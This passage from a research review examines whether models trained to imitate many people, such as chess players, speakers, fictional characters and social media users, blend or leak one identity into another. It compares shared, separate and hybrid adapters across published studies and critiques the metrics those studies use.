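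In another experiment, the researchers averaged the vectors of two sampled chess players and rated the resulting moves with Stockfish's scoring rules, which cover things like danger to the king and use of the two bishops. The ratings fell between those of the original players. For 100 pairs of a weak and a strong player, the researchers also moved in small steps from the weak player's vector to the strong player's, and simulated 1,000 games against the strong player at each step. The intermediate player's win rate rose roughly in a straight line to about half.

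An intermediate rating can arise in two ways. The network might play the first player's move in some games and the second player's in others, as the mixture formula predicts for an ideal unlabelled model. Or it might play moderately aggressive moves that neither player would choose. The average rating would be the same in both cases, so distinguishing them would require repeated samples from the same position.

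The merged vector results from the missing label. In the same kind of network, players with their own vectors remained easy to tell apart, so sharing weights didn't by itself turn them into an average. When Omi and colleagues split one player's games into separate batches and trained a vector on each, those vectors were far more similar to one another than to other players' vectors.

### Players with only twenty games

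Few people play enough chess to train a model on their games alone. In *Learning to Imitate with Less*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) estimate that 5,000 games take about 1,000 hours to play, and that under 1% of Lichess players have played that many. Their system, Maia4All, uses other people's games to make up for the shortage.

It starts from Maia-2, a single network with one learned vector for each of 11 skill levels. In the first stage, Tang and colleagues chose 1,100 "prototype" players with long histories, 100 from each level. They gave each player a vector of 128 numbers, then trained these vectors and the shared weights together. In the second stage, another network compares a newcomer's games with those of the prototypes and makes a starting vector from a weighted average of the closest matches' vectors. Further training then adjusts only that starting vector.

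With 20 games from a newcomer, the system predicted 53.2% of moves, compared with 51.5% for Maia-2. Fitting a personal vector without the first stage reached only 51.9%, so most of the gain depended on the earlier joint training. The starting vector, a blend of similar people, gave 51.7% before any adjustment to the newcomer's own moves. This was about as good as a skill-level average, and doing clearly better required the newcomer's own data.

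Joint training made the network worse at imitating the generic player. When Tang and colleagues used the old skill-level vectors in the network that had learned 1,100 individuals, accuracy fell from 51.5% to 50.1%. The shared weights had come to depend on personal vectors, much as a language model trained with labels can get worse at unlabelled text.

Updating the shared weights for newcomers lowered accuracy by about a quarter of a point with 20 games and raised it by 0.3 points with about 500. Freezing the weights also ensures that adding a newcomer can't make the network forget anyone it learned earlier.

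Predictions were also worse when the prototypes came only from weak, only from middling or only from strong players than when they were spread evenly across skill levels. With a broad set, the matching network identified the right player among the 1,100 prototypes 89% of the time from about 20 games. These results fit the pattern found for languages, where a second language helped a model that had little data and harmed one that had plenty. But Tang and colleagues did not test single-player models, reasoning that such models need more games. The claim that joint training beats separate training here therefore rests on the earlier failure at 1,000 games.

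### Grandmasters

The best players are harder to tell apart, since they often find the same good move. In *Mixture of Masters*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a separate copy of a small chess language model for each of ten grandmasters, using 1,200 to 11,000 games per person. The training loss counted only the grandmaster's own moves.

On average, each copy predicted 48.3% of its own grandmaster's moves. The other nine copies averaged 46.6% on the same games, and the original model averaged 46.3%. The advantage was nearly four percentage points for one grandmaster and absent for another, whose own copy scored 46.5% while the others averaged 46.6%. Imitations of elite players therefore differ only slightly even when each player has a separate copy, so a study of interference among them would have little loss of individual style to measure.

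Frisoni and colleagues then combined the five strongest copies into one model. At each of many points in the network, a trained router chooses two of the five and weights their outputs, while the remaining parameters are plain averages of the five copies' parameters. This mixture played better than any single copy at all six Stockfish levels tested. It also beat a model fine-tuned on the pooled games of all the grandmasters and three control mixtures whose components were trained on random portions of those games.

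They present the mixture as a remedy for pooled training, which they think dilutes individual styles into generic play. The comparison with the pooled model measures games won, so it doesn't test that view. The pooled model could have won less often and still predicted each grandmaster's moves well. The mixture doesn't imitate any one grandmaster, since it can draw on different grandmasters between moves and even within a single move.

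The router gives some evidence that separately trained players stay distinct. Its two preferred copies received at least half of the total weight in 99.9% of cases, compared with 18% to 21% in the random controls. Half is a low threshold, because an equal split among the five copies would give any two of them 40%. At a threshold of 70%, the figures were 22% for the router and zero for the controls.

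*Amadeus* (2026) models eight grandmasters using two methods with different risks of interference. One learns a vector of 128 numbers for each grandmaster and freezes the rest of the network, so one grandmaster's games can't affect another's imitation. The other trains a vector for each grandmaster along with a shared network that describes the style of possible moves. Training on all eight players' games changes the shared network's weights, so interference is possible.

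All these studies rely on the share of moves predicted correctly, which can penalise a good imitation. Suppose that in some position a player chooses one move 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. A model that always predicts the first move is right 60% of the time. A model that chooses each move exactly as often as the player does matches only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) examines this problem using models of 16 world champions. Adding a limited search through possible continuations made the models match fewer moves but brought their play closer to the champions' on a measure that compares whole distributions. A small gap in move accuracy could therefore hide a larger change in how varied an imitation's play is, or how typical it is of the player.

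### Voices that leak

A speech model trained on several people takes a text and a requested speaker as inputs. Speaker leakage, in which the voice doesn't match the requested speaker, may affect only certain sentences or parts of a sentence. *Automatic Evaluation of Speaker Similarity* points out that finding it by ear therefore takes a lot of listening. The study collected 730,308 listener ratings of how alike two recordings sounded and trained a small network to predict them. The network's predictions correlated 0.78 with the average ratings, close to the 0.84 correlation between two random halves of the listeners. The network did almost as well on one-second pieces, so software can look for leakage within a sentence.

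Training can also discourage a model from ignoring the speaker. van den Oord, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Parallel WaveNet*, trained a fast "student" model to copy a slow "teacher". One part of the training minimised

D(S(c₁) ‖ T(c₁)) − 0.3 × D(S(c₁) ‖ T(c₂)).

D measures how far the student's distribution S is from the teacher's distribution T. The condition c₁ contains the correct information, such as the text and the speaker's identity, and c₂ is a condition drawn at random. The first term pulls the student towards the teacher's output for c₁, and the second pushes it away from the teacher's output for c₂, which penalizes audio that would suit any speaker.

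"Leakage" has another meaning in voice conversion, where a model turns a recording of one person into the voice of another. *Quantifying Source Speaker Leakage in One-to-One Voice Conversion* (2025) found that the converted audio can reveal the original speaker, even when the model converts only one person's voice into one other's. This leakage comes from the input recording, so using a separate model for each pair of people doesn't prevent it.

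### One speaker or seven

*Effect of data reduction on sequence-to-sequence neural TTS* (Latorre, Lachowicz and colleagues, 2018) makes a nearly ideal comparison between speech models trained on one person and models trained on seven people together, with a label for each speaker. In one pairing, the single-speaker model was trained on 8,500 recorded sentences from the target speaker, and the joint model was trained on the same number from the target plus 8,500 from each of the other six.

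They first counted how many sentences each model spoke without skipping sounds, repeating itself or getting stuck.

| Speakers in training | Sentences per speaker | Spoken without such faults |
|---|---|---|
| One | 8,500 | 35.4% |
| One | 15,000 | 46.2% |
| One | 25,000 | 69.3% |
| Seven | 2,500 | 54.5% |
| Seven | 5,000 | 93.5% |
| Seven | 8,500 | 95.6% |

Joint training made the models much more reliable at getting through a sentence, though this has little to do with keeping a persona stable. Latorre and colleagues think that training on a mixture of speakers makes the model better at matching text to sound, which is necessary for every voice.

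Listeners then rated sentences that all the models had spoken properly. With 8,500 sentences per speaker, the joint model sounded slightly more natural than the single-speaker models, with a median of 63 out of 100 against 61. A single-speaker model trained on 25,000 sentences scored 68 against 67 for the same joint model. For likeness to the target speaker, the single-speaker models averaged 70.7 and the seven-speaker models between 72.1 and 73.2, but the differences weren't statistically significant. At 8,500 sentences each, the joint model scored higher for three of the five speakers who had a usable single-speaker model, and lower for the other two. Four of the seven single-speaker models trained on 8,500 sentences were too unstable to include in the naturalness test, so the ratings, if anything, overstate how well single-speaker training works.

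Purwar and Choudhary (2026) obtained a less favourable result with newer technology in *When Fine-Tuning Fails and when it Generalises*. They fine-tuned adapters on a speech model built around a small language model. The speech model also receives a short recording of the target voice each time it generates speech. Software rated how closely the output matched the voices of three audiobook readers, on a scale from 0 to 1. Separate adapters scored 0.774 on average, one adapter shared by the three readers scored 0.738, and one shared by six readers scored 0.721.

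The shared adapters had less data for each voice. The three-reader version used two hours per person, while each separate adapter used 3.5 to 3.9 hours. But halving the shared data to one hour per person lowered the score only to 0.735, so lack of data probably doesn't explain the whole loss. The result also depended on when training stopped. The three-reader adapter averaged 0.760 after 1,000 steps, much closer to the separate adapters, and later fell to 0.738. With three voices and such small differences, this is modest evidence of interference.

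The loss looks larger next to the gain from fine-tuning. In another set of tests in the same study, these three voices averaged 0.736 without fine-tuning and 0.813 with separate adapters. Conditions differed between the two sets, but the shared adapter may have lost most of the likeness that fine-tuning adds. Imitation of voices outside the training set may also have worsened. Three other readers averaged 0.466 with the untuned model and 0.425 with the adapter trained on the first three, though these figures also come from different sets of tests.

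Sound quality showed the opposite pattern. Those three other readers had less varied and often noisier recordings. The adapter not trained on their recordings scored 3.81 out of 5 on predicted quality for them, while their own adapters scored 3.51. Fine-tuning on one reader reproduces the noise in that reader's recordings along with the voice. Training on several people can remove such flaws, but it can also lose some of the likeness.

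Latorre and colleagues found no loss of likeness, but Purwar and Choudhary did, possibly because their models differed in prior training. The 2018 models had to learn to produce speech from the training set alone, so recordings of six extra people helped a great deal. The 2026 model had already learned from a large body of recordings, so the extra people's recordings added less. Developers who fine-tune language models also usually start with a model that has already been trained on a large body of data.

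*Training Text-to-Speech Model with Purely Synthetic Data* (2025) found that when a model learns speech from scratch, pronunciation and general quality stop improving much beyond about 50 training speakers, while likeness to the target voice improves until about 500. A network seems to need many examples of how voices differ before it can reproduce one well.

A speech model can also mix up voices within one conversation. *JoyVoice* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that can generate dialogue between several people. One error rate counts wrong characters in the Chinese output, and a stricter one also counts words spoken in the wrong person's voice. The two rates were 1.4% and 1.9% with two speakers, and 2.1% and 13.3% with four, so the words stayed mostly right but the voices got mixed up. The researchers blame a shortage of training conversations with that many people, though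 the software that assigns words to speakers also makes mistakes. They also fine-tuned the model on five people together, using two to three hours of speech from each and a tag such as "You are Speaker 1" in the prompt, but didn't compare the result with five separate models.

### From moves and voices to language

Language models can divide their weights the same way these systems do, into a frozen base, shared adapters and a short private vector for each person. Tang and colleagues have already used author tokens in place of player vectors to capture writing style.

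The effect of data quantity probably carries over too. The private message archives in *IMPersona* averaged 13,000 examples, or about 325 chess games if one reply counts as one decision. Separate chess models needed somewhere between 1,000 and 5,000 games to beat a skill-level average. The comparison is rough because a reply contains many words and reveals more than a single move, but it suggests that an ordinary person's archive is in the range where other people's data can help.

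Chess can't show whether opinions or facts leak between identities, because moves don't express beliefs. Moves can show whether a player is cautious or reckless, but not where the player lives or whether they eat meat. They also can't show whether a person's answers to related questions are consistent. Speech tests have the same limits, because the experimenter supplies the words.

The labels are also much cleaner. Every move in a game record is labeled with its player, and the program applies that player's vector to every prediction. In speech, a person's voice is audible in almost every second, so a model that ignores the speaker makes larger errors throughout training. In text, the label helps predict only a few words, so training does less to teach the model what it means. Real archives also contain quotations, forwarded messages and shared accounts, which put one person's words under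 another's name. The closest chess experiment to this merged two players' games, and it produced an average of the two players.

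## Language models trained on many characters

Role-play tests can show whether facts about one person end up in the imitation of another. For example, an imitation of Beethoven might include a memory of crossing the Rubicon, which Julius Caesar did. Researchers have trained models to imitate many real and fictional characters, and the characters share more of the weights in some models than in others. However, most of their tests rate each imitation as a whole, so one misplaced memory hardly affects the score.

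### One model per character

*Character-LLM* describes nine separate models, one each for characters such as Beethoven, Caesar, Socrates, Hermione Granger and Lord Voldemort. GPT-3.5 wrote the training data. From a profile such as a Wikipedia page, it listed scenes that had probably happened in the character's life, then wrote each as a script that included the character's thoughts. This produced about 1,600 scenes and 754,000 words per character. To make each model, the researchers fine-tuned all 7 billion weights of LLaMA on one character's scenes.

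They trained a separate model for each character to prevent a "collision of knowledge", which they expected to cause character hallucination. They report that this made the role-play more accurate in preliminary experiments, but they give no figures. Their main tests compare the separate models only with prompted chat models, so readers can't use the paper's results to check whether separating the characters helped.

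The hallucinations that the researchers did demonstrate came instead from the base model's knowledge. A Beethoven model trained only on scenes from his life still answered a request to write a sorting program in Python. The researchers reduced the problem by also training each character on fewer than 100 "protective" scenes, in which someone asks about things the character couldn't know and the character is baffled. A model trained with these scenes replied that it didn't understand the question.

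A year later, *Neeko* (Yu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) compared separate and joint training on the same nine characters. It tested separate fully fine-tuned models, a single adapter shared by all the characters, and the paper's own system, also called Neeko, which gives each character a private part of one adapter. For the shared adapter, the character's name in the prompt served as the speaker label. GPT-3.5 rated the replies from 1 to 7.

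| | Separate models | Shared adapter | Neeko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 6.21 | 6.23 | 6.12 |
| Way of speaking | 4.71 | 5.00 | 4.96 |
| Knowledge of the character's world | 5.75 | 5.46 | 5.68 |
| Real-world knowledge | 6.36 | 6.04 | 6.15 |
| Avoiding hallucination | 6.55 | 6.35 | 6.44 |
| Relevance | 6.81 | 6.61 | 6.72 |
| Stability in long conversations | 2.99 | 3.05 | 3.17 |
| Average | 5.62 | 5.54 | 5.61 |

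The averages are nearly equal. The shared adapter matched or beat the separate models on behaviour and speech but scored 0.2 to 0.3 points lower on all three knowledge measures, as would be expected if the characters' knowledge interfered. However, the separate models had far more capacity to store facts, because training adjusted all 7 billion of their weights but only 4.2 million in the shared adapter.

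Neeko's scores help separate these explanations. It used only 2.3 million adapter weights at a time and still beat the shared adapter on all three knowledge scores. The result only partly held with another base model, ChatGLM, where Neeko led by 5.70 to 5.59 on knowledge of the character's world but trailed by 6.35 to 6.76 on avoiding hallucination. Differences this small and inconsistent are only weak evidence that the identities interfere.

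### A private block for each character

Neeko divides one adapter into blocks that don't overlap, one for each character. A block of rank p consists of p columns of the matrix B and the matching p rows of A. With eight characters and p = 4, the adapter has rank 32. The first character's block is columns and rows 1 to 4, the second's is 5 to 8, and so on. Training on one character changes only that character's block, so using a single block is equivalent to loading a separate adapter of rank 4.

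A gate chooses which block to activate. The system stores a vector for each character's profile, turns the user's request into another vector and finds the closest profile, so it can identify Voldemort from a description that doesn't name him. The gate then computes softmax(W e), where e is the chosen profile's vector and W is a learned matrix, and activates the block with the highest weight. It picked the right block every time for the characters in training; a wrong choice would have produced a different character.

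Yu and colleagues also trained the system on eight characters and then added a ninth in two ways. "Expansion" freezes the old blocks and trains a new one on the new character's data. "Fusion" needs no new dialogue, because it builds the new character from a weighted sum of the existing blocks, with weights that depend on the character's profile. Expansion averaged 5.62, fusion averaged 5.57, and a shared adapter trained further on the new character averaged 5.48. Fusion scored lowest for way of speaking, at 4.27, against 4.83 for expansion. Similarly, in chess, a blend of similar players predicted a new player's moves hardly better than a skill-level average.

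These scores are for the new character only, so they can't confirm Yu and colleagues' suggestion that the shared adapter did poorly because it forgot the earlier ones. To measure forgetting, they would have had to test the first eight characters again after adding the new one. Neeko's frozen blocks can't change, but how much the shared adapter forgot is unknown. *EvoTale* separates characters less strictly in image models. Each character uses a small subset of one fixed set of directions, so earlier characters can affect a later one only along directions they share.

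The Neeko study's closest equivalent to a leakage test used 90 conversations in which the requested character changed in each of five rounds. GPT-3.5 rated how cleanly the model switched. Neeko scored 5.87, the shared adapter 5.83 and a prompted model 5.67, so private blocks made almost no difference in this test. The test can't separate the effects of training from those of the conversation, because the earlier character's lines were still in the prompt.

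### Half personal, half shared

Private blocks also prevent characters from learning from one another's data. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *HyCoRA*, therefore split the adapter in a different way. Every character gets a personal matrix A, and all characters share the matrix B:

output = W₀x + (α/r) B_shared A_character x

Here α is a fixed scaling factor and r is the rank. The personal matrix reduces the input x to r numbers, and the shared matrix turns those numbers into a change in the layer's output. Every character's change is therefore a combination of the same r columns of B, but the combination a given input produces differs between characters.

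Training adjusts the personal matrices indirectly, through a hypernetwork, which is a small network that generates another network's weights. The hypernetwork takes one learned vector for the character and one for the layer, passes them through several small layers and expands the result h into a full matrix, A = U(Dh + b₁) + b₂. The thin matrices U and D keep this last step small. Only the character's vector is specific to one character, so training on one character also changes the shared hypernetwork and, through it, everyone else's personal matrix. In this respect the design resembles the chess network with shared adapters and private style vectors, and it leaves room for interference.

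A shared hypernetwork might generate nearly the same matrix for everyone, so Yang and colleagues added a contrastive loss. For each training example, the system projects the character's vector and the model's final hidden state for the reply into a common space, where it can measure their similarity. For a character's vector and one of that character's own replies, the loss is

−log [exp(s⁺/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ)],

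where s⁺ is the similarity between the two, the sum runs over all the replies in the batch, and τ sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences. Suppose that τ is 0.1, and that a character's vector has a similarity of 0.8 to the character's own reply and 0.6 to someone else's. The loss is then 0.13. If the second similarity falls to 0.2, the loss drops to 0.002. Training thus pulls each vector towards the character's own replies and away from other people's. The researchers switch this loss on only after the model has begun to represent whole sentences, and then increase its weight steadily.

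The loss could exaggerate the differences between characters, because it pushes them apart even on questions they would answer the same way. Removing the loss lowered the system's word-overlap scores by only 0.3 to 0.8 points out of 100.

Later systems generate a whole adapter from a written profile, so a new character needs no training of its own. *PHASE-Tree* (2026) lists several such systems and uses the technique to save the prompt space a profile would take up.

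### Shared, separate and hybrid adapters on RoleBench

Yang and colleagues tested HyCoRA on RoleBench, which has 168,093 samples for 100 characters, 95 English-speaking and five Chinese-speaking. Its general questions test a character's tone and personality, and its specific questions test knowledge of the character's background. One of the scores, ROUGE-L, depends on the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both a reply and a reference answer. Yang and colleagues also had GPT-4 rank the replies and calculated how often each method won. The shared adapter's score comes first in each cell.

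| Characters and base model | General, ROUGE-L | Specific, ROUGE-L | GPT-4 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Chinese, ChatGLM2 | 50.22 / 50.69 | 30.14 / 30.71 | 0.36 / 0.56 |
| 5 Chinese, Qwen2 | 50.60 / 51.18 | 31.92 / 32.02 | 0.38 / 0.52 |
| 5 Chinese, Qwen2.5 | 50.25 / 50.65 | 31.65 / 32.51 | 0.42 / 0.50 |
| 95 English, LLaMA-2 | 37.11 / 37.65 | 31.14 / 31.31 | 0.32 / 0.36 |

The hybrid led by less than a point on word overlap, while GPT-4 preferred it by a wide margin for the Chinese characters. These results are compatible because a catchphrase adds only a few words but can make an imitation much more convincing. In one example, a user asks the Monkey King, a hero of Chinese legend, how many justices sit on the US Supreme Court. The shared adapter's Monkey King uses a catchphrase and answers nine. The hybrid's Monkey King first protests that he knows only gods, demons and the human world,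 then also answers nine. The hybrid's reply sounds more like him, but both replies contain a character hallucination, since he shouldn't know the answer.

These results don't clearly show that sharing one adapter blurred the characters. If crowding explained the hybrid's advantage, that advantage should have been largest with 95 characters. Instead, the hybrid's lead in GPT-4's rankings was smallest there, and its lead on word overlap was within the range for the five Chinese characters. This isn't a clean test either, because the language and base model also changed between the two groups. The methods also identified the speaker differently, with the shared adapter relying on a written description of the character and the hybrid on a learned vector. Yang and colleagues think the hybrid might do better in English if it received the descriptions too.

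They tested fully separate adapters only on the five Chinese characters, because of the cost. With Qwen2, these adapters scored below 50 on general questions for four of the five characters. If each character counts equally, the fifth would have needed about 62.5 to raise the average to the shared adapter's 50.6, so separate training appears to have done worse than full sharing. The hybrid also usually beat the separate adapters, in one case by 54.3 to 49.5, but it lost by 30.9 to 32.0 on one character's specific questions.

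Yang and colleagues attribute the separate adapters' worse results to a shortage of data for each one. RoleBench has about 1,700 samples per character on average. The chess models trained on 1,000 games of one player also did worse than a model of the average player, and Sui and colleagues' hybrid for real users also beat separate adapters. In all these cases, other people's data helped more than any interference harmed, but the experiments can't show whether interference would become visible with ten times as much data per character.

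In HyCoRA's ablation test, the system scored worst on three of four measures when the hypernetwork generated both A and B for each character. Its ROUGE-L on general questions was 48.89, compared with 49.78 for a shared A and personal B, 50.22 for an ordinary shared adapter, and 50.69 for the usual HyCoRA design. However, when Yang and colleagues plotted the generated matrices, different characters' matrices were harder to tell apart in this version than in the half-shared ones, even though more of its weights were meant to be personal. All of these matrices also came from one hypernetwork trained on every character, so the low score is weak evidence about adapters trained separately.

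### Hermione alone or with the others

Kong, Luo and colleagues (2024) made a more direct comparison in *SHARP* by training the same base models either on one character alone or on all characters together (14,000 examples). They used both full fine-tuning and adapters, at three model sizes. Each model then played Hermione Granger while other characters made simple claims, such as that all eggs are square, and asked whether she agreed. Kong and colleagues assumed that a faithful imitation would agree with her friends and disagree with her enemies, whether or not the claim was true.

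They counted the share S of false claims that Hermione didn't reject and the share A of true claims that she didn't accept. Their score is the average of S − A for each friend and A − S for each enemy. With adapters, joint training scored 0.5 to 3.3 points higher than training on one character at all three sizes. With full fine-tuning, training on one character scored 0.8 and 1.4 points higher at the two smaller sizes and 0.2 points lower at the largest, so the effect of joint training looks small and inconsistent there.

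However, the score partly depends on how agreeable the model is towards everyone. The study's other tests on Harry Potter use three friends and two enemies. F is the average of S − A for the friends, and E is the average for the enemies. If this test also uses three friends and two enemies, the published score is (3F − 2E)/5, and the published overall rates give (3F + 2E)/5. Solving these equations gives F − E, the difference in how Hermione treats friends and enemies, in percentage points.

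| Training method and model size | One character | All characters |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, 4 billion weights | 19.9 | 5.8 |
| Full fine-tuning, 7 billion | 22.2 | 2.8 |
| Full fine-tuning, 14 billion | 10.3 | 4.0 |
| Adapter, 4 billion | 17.0 | 18.8 |
| Adapter, 7 billion | 26.4 | 35.7 |
| Adapter, 14 billion | 10.3 | 15.8 |

On this measure, joint training with full fine-tuning removed most of the difference between friends and enemies at every size, while joint training with adapters increased it. The same calculation gives the same ordering at every size when software adds a character profile to the prompt.

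The full fine-tuning result is the clearest sign of identity interference in these role-play experiments, because it comes from a comparison with training on one character. However, Kong and colleagues trained only one model for each of the 15 combinations of size and method. At the two smaller sizes, the fully fine-tuned single-character models also gave the wrong answer to more of the claims than the joint models did, about 22% against 11%. They failed to accept 68% of the true claims at one size and 76% at the other. Kong and colleagues attribute this to the limited data for a single role. So in the same models, the other characters' data improved Hermione's grasp of ordinary facts but weakened her loyalties.

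A shared adapter of rank 8 gained from extra characters. This contradicts a simple prediction from theory that the adapter should suffer more from them than a fully adjustable model if limited capacity were the main problem. Kong and colleagues suspect that a method with few adjustable weights benefits from seeing all the data.

In another test of public models, Neeko scored 2.1 on Kong and colleagues' original measure, while the separate models from *Character-LLM* scored 6.5. They suggest that combining the characters may have led the model to confuse their relationships. But the two systems started from different base models, and both had to play Harry Potter, although their training data included only one of his friends, Hermione. So this comparison can't show whether training on other characters makes a model worse at imitating a character it has learned.

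### Finding one character in another's speech

Loyalty scores can't detect leakage between characters, because Hermione could contradict her enemies in Voldemort's words and still get the top score. Word-overlap metrics can even score a leaked reply higher than an accurate one. Suppose Mira, who has no dog, really wrote "i went to the beach with my sister". The reply "i went to the beach with biscuit" names Tom's dog but has a ROUGE-L score of 0.80, while "saw my sister, we swam" fits the facts but scores only 0.31.

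Accuracy on questions about a persona can also fail to reveal blending. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026) reports a test on 400 personas, each defined by a short list of attributes. A standard adapter scored 0.999 for accuracy, yet its output moved towards an average persona and was about half as diverse as output from the study's own method. Another method kept the personas as distinct as the study's method did, but its output was a fifth as diverse and scored highest for exaggeration. Exaggerated personas can therefore score well on a measure of distinctness.

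A better approach is to check whose speech a line resembles. Merrill and Srivastava (2025), in *Point of Order*, did this for real judges, school board members and councillors, using models fine-tuned on transcripts of their meetings. For each official, they trained a classifier to decide whether a line could be that person's. These classifiers accepted 51–61% of the fine-tuned models' lines, compared with 26–38% with prompting alone. A second classifier, which chose among all the speakers, picked the right one for only 20–33% of the fine-tuned models' lines. Many lines were plausible for the target person but not distinctive. This could reflect interference, but much of what officials say in meetings would suit any of them.

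Occhipinti, Guerini and Nissim (2025), in *When Harry Meets Superman*, tested one model fine-tuned on dialogue by many film characters. A second model tried to identify which of three similar biographies belonged to the speaker. Given the other speaker's lines and biography, it was right for 82% of real film dialogues, 59% of those from the fine-tuned model and 76% of those from a model that was only prompted. The prompted model's characters were easier to identify than the fine-tuned model's because it copied from the biographies, reusing 41% of their rare words, compared with 5% for the fine-tuned model and 6% in the real dialogues.

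Recognition of the fine-tuned model's characters fell from 70% to 50% when they talked to someone unexpected, such as a character from another film. Recognition of the prompted model's characters also fell, from 82% to 70%, so interference between characters trained into the same model can't be the whole explanation.

Studies from 2026 test whether characters say specific things they shouldn't. *CHARM* covers 40 characters from five cultural regions and includes questions about people and things outside each character's own world. When a model answers such a question, the researchers put the same question to a character who should know the answer. This often confirmed that the model had stored the fact and failed to withhold it. *SYNC* (2026) describes a method for expressing several personas at once, and scores each reply against the description of a persona that the prompt didn't request.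 The method aims for a high score, but the same scoring could detect unwanted leakage. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that traits may also pass from characters to the default assistant.

*The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) gives the most careful count of how often models reveal facts their characters couldn't know. In one scene, a character who knows no Spanish overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is in the warehouse, and a companion asks what they said. A second version changes only the object and its location. Zhang counts how often replies mention the fact from their own scene and subtracts how often they mention the fact from the other version, which corrects for lucky guesses. Across 11 open-weight models, this net rate was 67 percentage points for speech in an unknown language and 72 points for speech the character couldn't hear.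 When asked directly, most of these models correctly stated what the character could perceive. Five of six proprietary models rarely revealed the hidden fact. Giving a model only what its character could observe prevented the problem.

This leakage comes from the prompt, since Zhang didn't train the models on any characters. The twin design would also work for training. A developer could train one model on Mira's and Tom's messages and a second on the same messages with Biscuit renamed Pepper throughout. If the imitation of Mira mentions Biscuit in 6% of replies from the first model and 1% from the second, the net leakage is five percentage points. A third model, trained only on Mira's messages, would show how often the imitation of her invents a dog.

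## Language models trained on many users' writing

A model learns about Hermione and Beethoven in its general training, but it can learn about an ordinary person only from what that person has written, which may be a few dozen posts or reviews. Developers therefore also rely on other users' data. The harm this does depends on how much of what a model learns from one person's history is specific to that person.

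### One vector per Twitter user

Early chatbots trained on many people's conversations without speaker labels often contradicted themselves. *A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2016) describes one that answered Los Angeles when asked where it lived, Madrid when asked which city it lived in, and England when asked which country. It was trained on 25 million snippets of Twitter conversation and gave the likeliest reply to each question, which can produce contradictory answers to related questions.

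As a remedy, they gave each of 74,003 Twitter users a learned vector and trained all the vectors together with one network. The users averaged 92 conversational turns each. The network was an LSTM, an older design that writes a reply word by word while updating an internal state. Each update combined the previous state, the last word and the user's vector, so the vector could affect every word of the reply.

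Users who write similar replies end up with similar vectors, so the model can apply one user's answers to another. If one British-sounding user has said that they live in the UK, the model may give the same answer for another who never said where they live. This fills gaps in the data, but it becomes leakage if the second user has moved to Spain.

The vectors lowered perplexity on the users' real replies from 47.2 to 42.2. To test consistency, Li and colleagues wrote 24 pairs of questions whose answers should agree, such as one about the user's country and one about the user's city. Five judges compared answers from the model with vectors and the unlabelled model. Excluding ties, they judged the model with vectors more consistent in 56.7% of cases, but usually only somewhat. They judged it clearly more consistent in 6.1% of cases, and the unlabelled model clearly more consistent in 1.6%.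 When imitating one user, the model with vectors answered that its hometown was in Indonesia, then that it came from England. It also answered that its major was business, and later that it had studied psychology.

The judges knew nothing about the real users, so they could rate whether a model's answers were consistent but not whether they were true to the user. A model that consistently gave the same age and home city for every user would have scored very well. The study also didn't include models trained on one user each, which could hardly have learned to converse from 92 turns. The study shows that labels reduce the contradictions of an unlabelled mixture, but it can't show how much interference remains.

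### A private adapter on top of a shared one

Modern base models can already write, so it has become practical to train a separate adapter for each user. Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*, call their version OPPU, for "One PEFT Per User", where PEFT means fine-tuning only a small number of weights. They first trained one adapter on many users' records of a task and merged it into the base model. Then they froze the merged model and trained a private adapter for each of 100 users who were left out of the first stage and chosen for their long histories.

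They tested OPPU on LaMP, a benchmark that Salemi, Mysore and colleagues (2023) built from users' past behaviour. Its tasks include predicting the tag a user will give a film or the title a researcher will give a paper. Sui and colleagues later reran OPPU alongside LINEUP, their hybrid of shared components and eight personal numbers. In the table, ROUGE-1 measures how many individual words the model's text shares with the real text.

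| Task and measure | Untuned model | Shared adapter | Shared plus private (OPPU) | LINEUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film tags, accuracy | 3.2% | 47.0% | 61.9% | 64.5% |
| News categories, accuracy | 35.5% | 78.3% | 80.1% | 82.2% |
| Product ratings, average error in stars | 1.34 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Headlines, ROUGE-1 | 13.7 | 18.6 | 21.6 | 22.2 |
| Paper titles, ROUGE-1 | 15.6 | 47.7 | 53.5 | 56.4 |
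| Tweets, ROUGE-1 | 13.1 | 52.0 | 56.4 | 59.4 |

Training on other people's records accounts for most of OPPU's improvement over the untuned model, from 62% for headlines to 97% for ratings. But much of that gain probably comes from learning what kind of answer the task requires. The untuned model scored 3.2% on film tags, below the 6.7% that random guessing among the 15 tags would average. Neither study trained a private adapter directly on the untuned model, so the results don't show how well a user's own records would have worked alone.

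The private adapters learned something about how each person uses tags. In Tan and colleagues' original tests, adapters trained on both the descriptions and the tags in a user's history reached 60.0% accuracy on film tags. Training on only the descriptions gave 48.6% and on only the tags 49.9%, both little better than the shared adapter's 47.8%. Pasting one relevant old record into the prompt worked nearly as well as a private adapter for film tags, and better for tweets. But when only a user's least relevant records were available, the prompt method lost its advantage on most tasks, and the private adapters' performance declined less.

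Tan and colleagues also compared the private adapters' weights and found cosine similarities of roughly 0.4 to 0.7 between users, even though the adapters had never shared any training data. Some of that similarity could come from initialization, if every adapter began with the same random matrix A.

### What separately trained adapters have in common

The overlap that Sui and colleagues found, with 32 common directions capturing 54% to 68% of other users' adapters, depends less on the starting point. They looked at the whole correction D = BA that an adapter adds to a layer, at 64 places in the model. Each correction changes an output of 4,096 numbers. If the matrix Q holds the 32 directions, the measure for each user is

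coverage = ‖QᵀD‖² / ‖D‖²,

the share of that user's correction that lies in those directions. For 32 random directions it was 0.78%, which is simply 32 divided by 4,096.

So much overlap could mean that people differ in a limited number of recurring ways, or that any further training on film tags moves the model in the same directions, whoever wrote the tags. To find out, Sui and colleagues shuffled the users' records into "pseudo-users" of the same sizes and trained an adapter on each. The directions these adapters had in common still captured a large part of the real users' corrections.

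| Task | Directions from real users | Directions from pseudo-users |
|---|---|---|
| Film tags | 54.1% | 37.7% |
| News categories | 62.1% | 41.1% |
| Paper titles | 67.9% | 53.6% |
| Tweets | 62.0% | 46.2% |

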